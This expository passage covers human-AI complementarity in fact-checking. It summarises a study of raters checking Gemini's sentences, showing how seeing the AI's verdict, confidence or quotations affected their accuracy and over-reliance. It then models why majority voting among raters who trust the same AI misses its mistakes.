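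How a company presents the AI's work can affect how much people rely on it. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked online raters to check the factual accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, a majority vote of several raters 80.6%, and an AI fact-checker 87.7%.

The AI fact-checker was much less accurate on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest. It was right on 60.5% of them, while the human majority was right on 71.3%. Using the human verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. This worked because people and the AI did not always make mistakes on the same sentences.

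Jain and colleagues then showed different groups of raters different parts of the fact-checker's work. The table shows how this affected individual raters' accuracy on the 280 sentences, compared with raters who had no help.

| What raters saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results only | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Search results and selected quotations | Helped | No clear effect |
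| Verdict only | Helped | No clear effect |
| Verdict and confidence | Helped | Harmed |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict, with or without confidence | Helped | Harmed |
| Opposing cases for "accurate" and "inaccurate" | No clear effect | No clear effect |

Raters relied on the AI too much when they saw its verdict with its reasoning or confidence. Only the search results with selected quotations improved accuracy significantly overall, from 69.3% to 73.3%. Raters who saw them had to reach their own conclusion, and some of the quotations may have been useful even when the AI had drawn the wrong conclusion from them. The opposing cases, a short form of debate, did not make raters rely on the AI too much, but did not help them either. Raters may have ignored these cases because they had to read twice as much text as in any other condition.

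In a follow-up, Jain and colleagues showed several raters the same quotations and then combined their verdicts. On the 280 sentences, individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority vote was right 84.5% of the time. With the AI's verdicts on the other sentences included, overall accuracy was 91.3%. The nine-point gain from voting suggests that the raters still made many different mistakes despite seeing the same quotations. Some of them had taken part before, so practice may explain part of their accuracy.

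In later experiments with more practised raters, the quotations no longer helped on the 280 sentences, and showing raters the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate on those sentences. A company would therefore have to keep testing whether the help it gives raters still works.

### When the whole group trusts the same AI

Raters who habitually trust the AI share a source of error. Suppose five raters judge an AI that is right 75% of the time. Each rater usually accepts its answer, but occasionally notices something that makes her object. She objects to 20% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. For simplicity, the raters decide independently whether to object.

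| | AI's answer is right | AI's answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One rater gives the correct verdict | 95% | 20% |
| Majority of five gives the correct verdict | 99.9% | 6% |
| At least one of the five objects | 23% | 67% |

A single rater and a majority vote of five raters are both about 76% accurate overall, but the majority catches far fewer of the AI's mistakes. Voting removes the occasional objection to a right answer, but also most of the objections to wrong ones. A company that uses raters to catch the AI's mistakes would therefore do worse with the majority vote than with a single rater.

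Discussion could do much better, because 67% of the wrong answers draw an objection from at least one rater. If discussion always led the group to accept the sound objections and dismiss the rest, the group would catch all of these mistakes without rejecting any right answers. But the group has to tell which objections are sound, and only about half of the answers that draw an objection are wrong, because right answers are more common than wrong ones.

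If a rater objects that step 63 of a long proof does not follow, and no other rater understands that step, the others have only her word against the AI's. They know that the AI is usually right, and three or four colleagues have probably accepted its answer already. Those colleagues may not have checked it, and if they did not, their agreement adds no evidence, as with the followers of Goldman's guru, who believe whatever he says.

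A company could ask each rater to record, before any discussion, which steps she checked herself and which she accepted because the AI had written them. If five raters approved an answer but none had checked step 63, the company would see this in their records and could send that step to a specialist or treat the answer as unverified.
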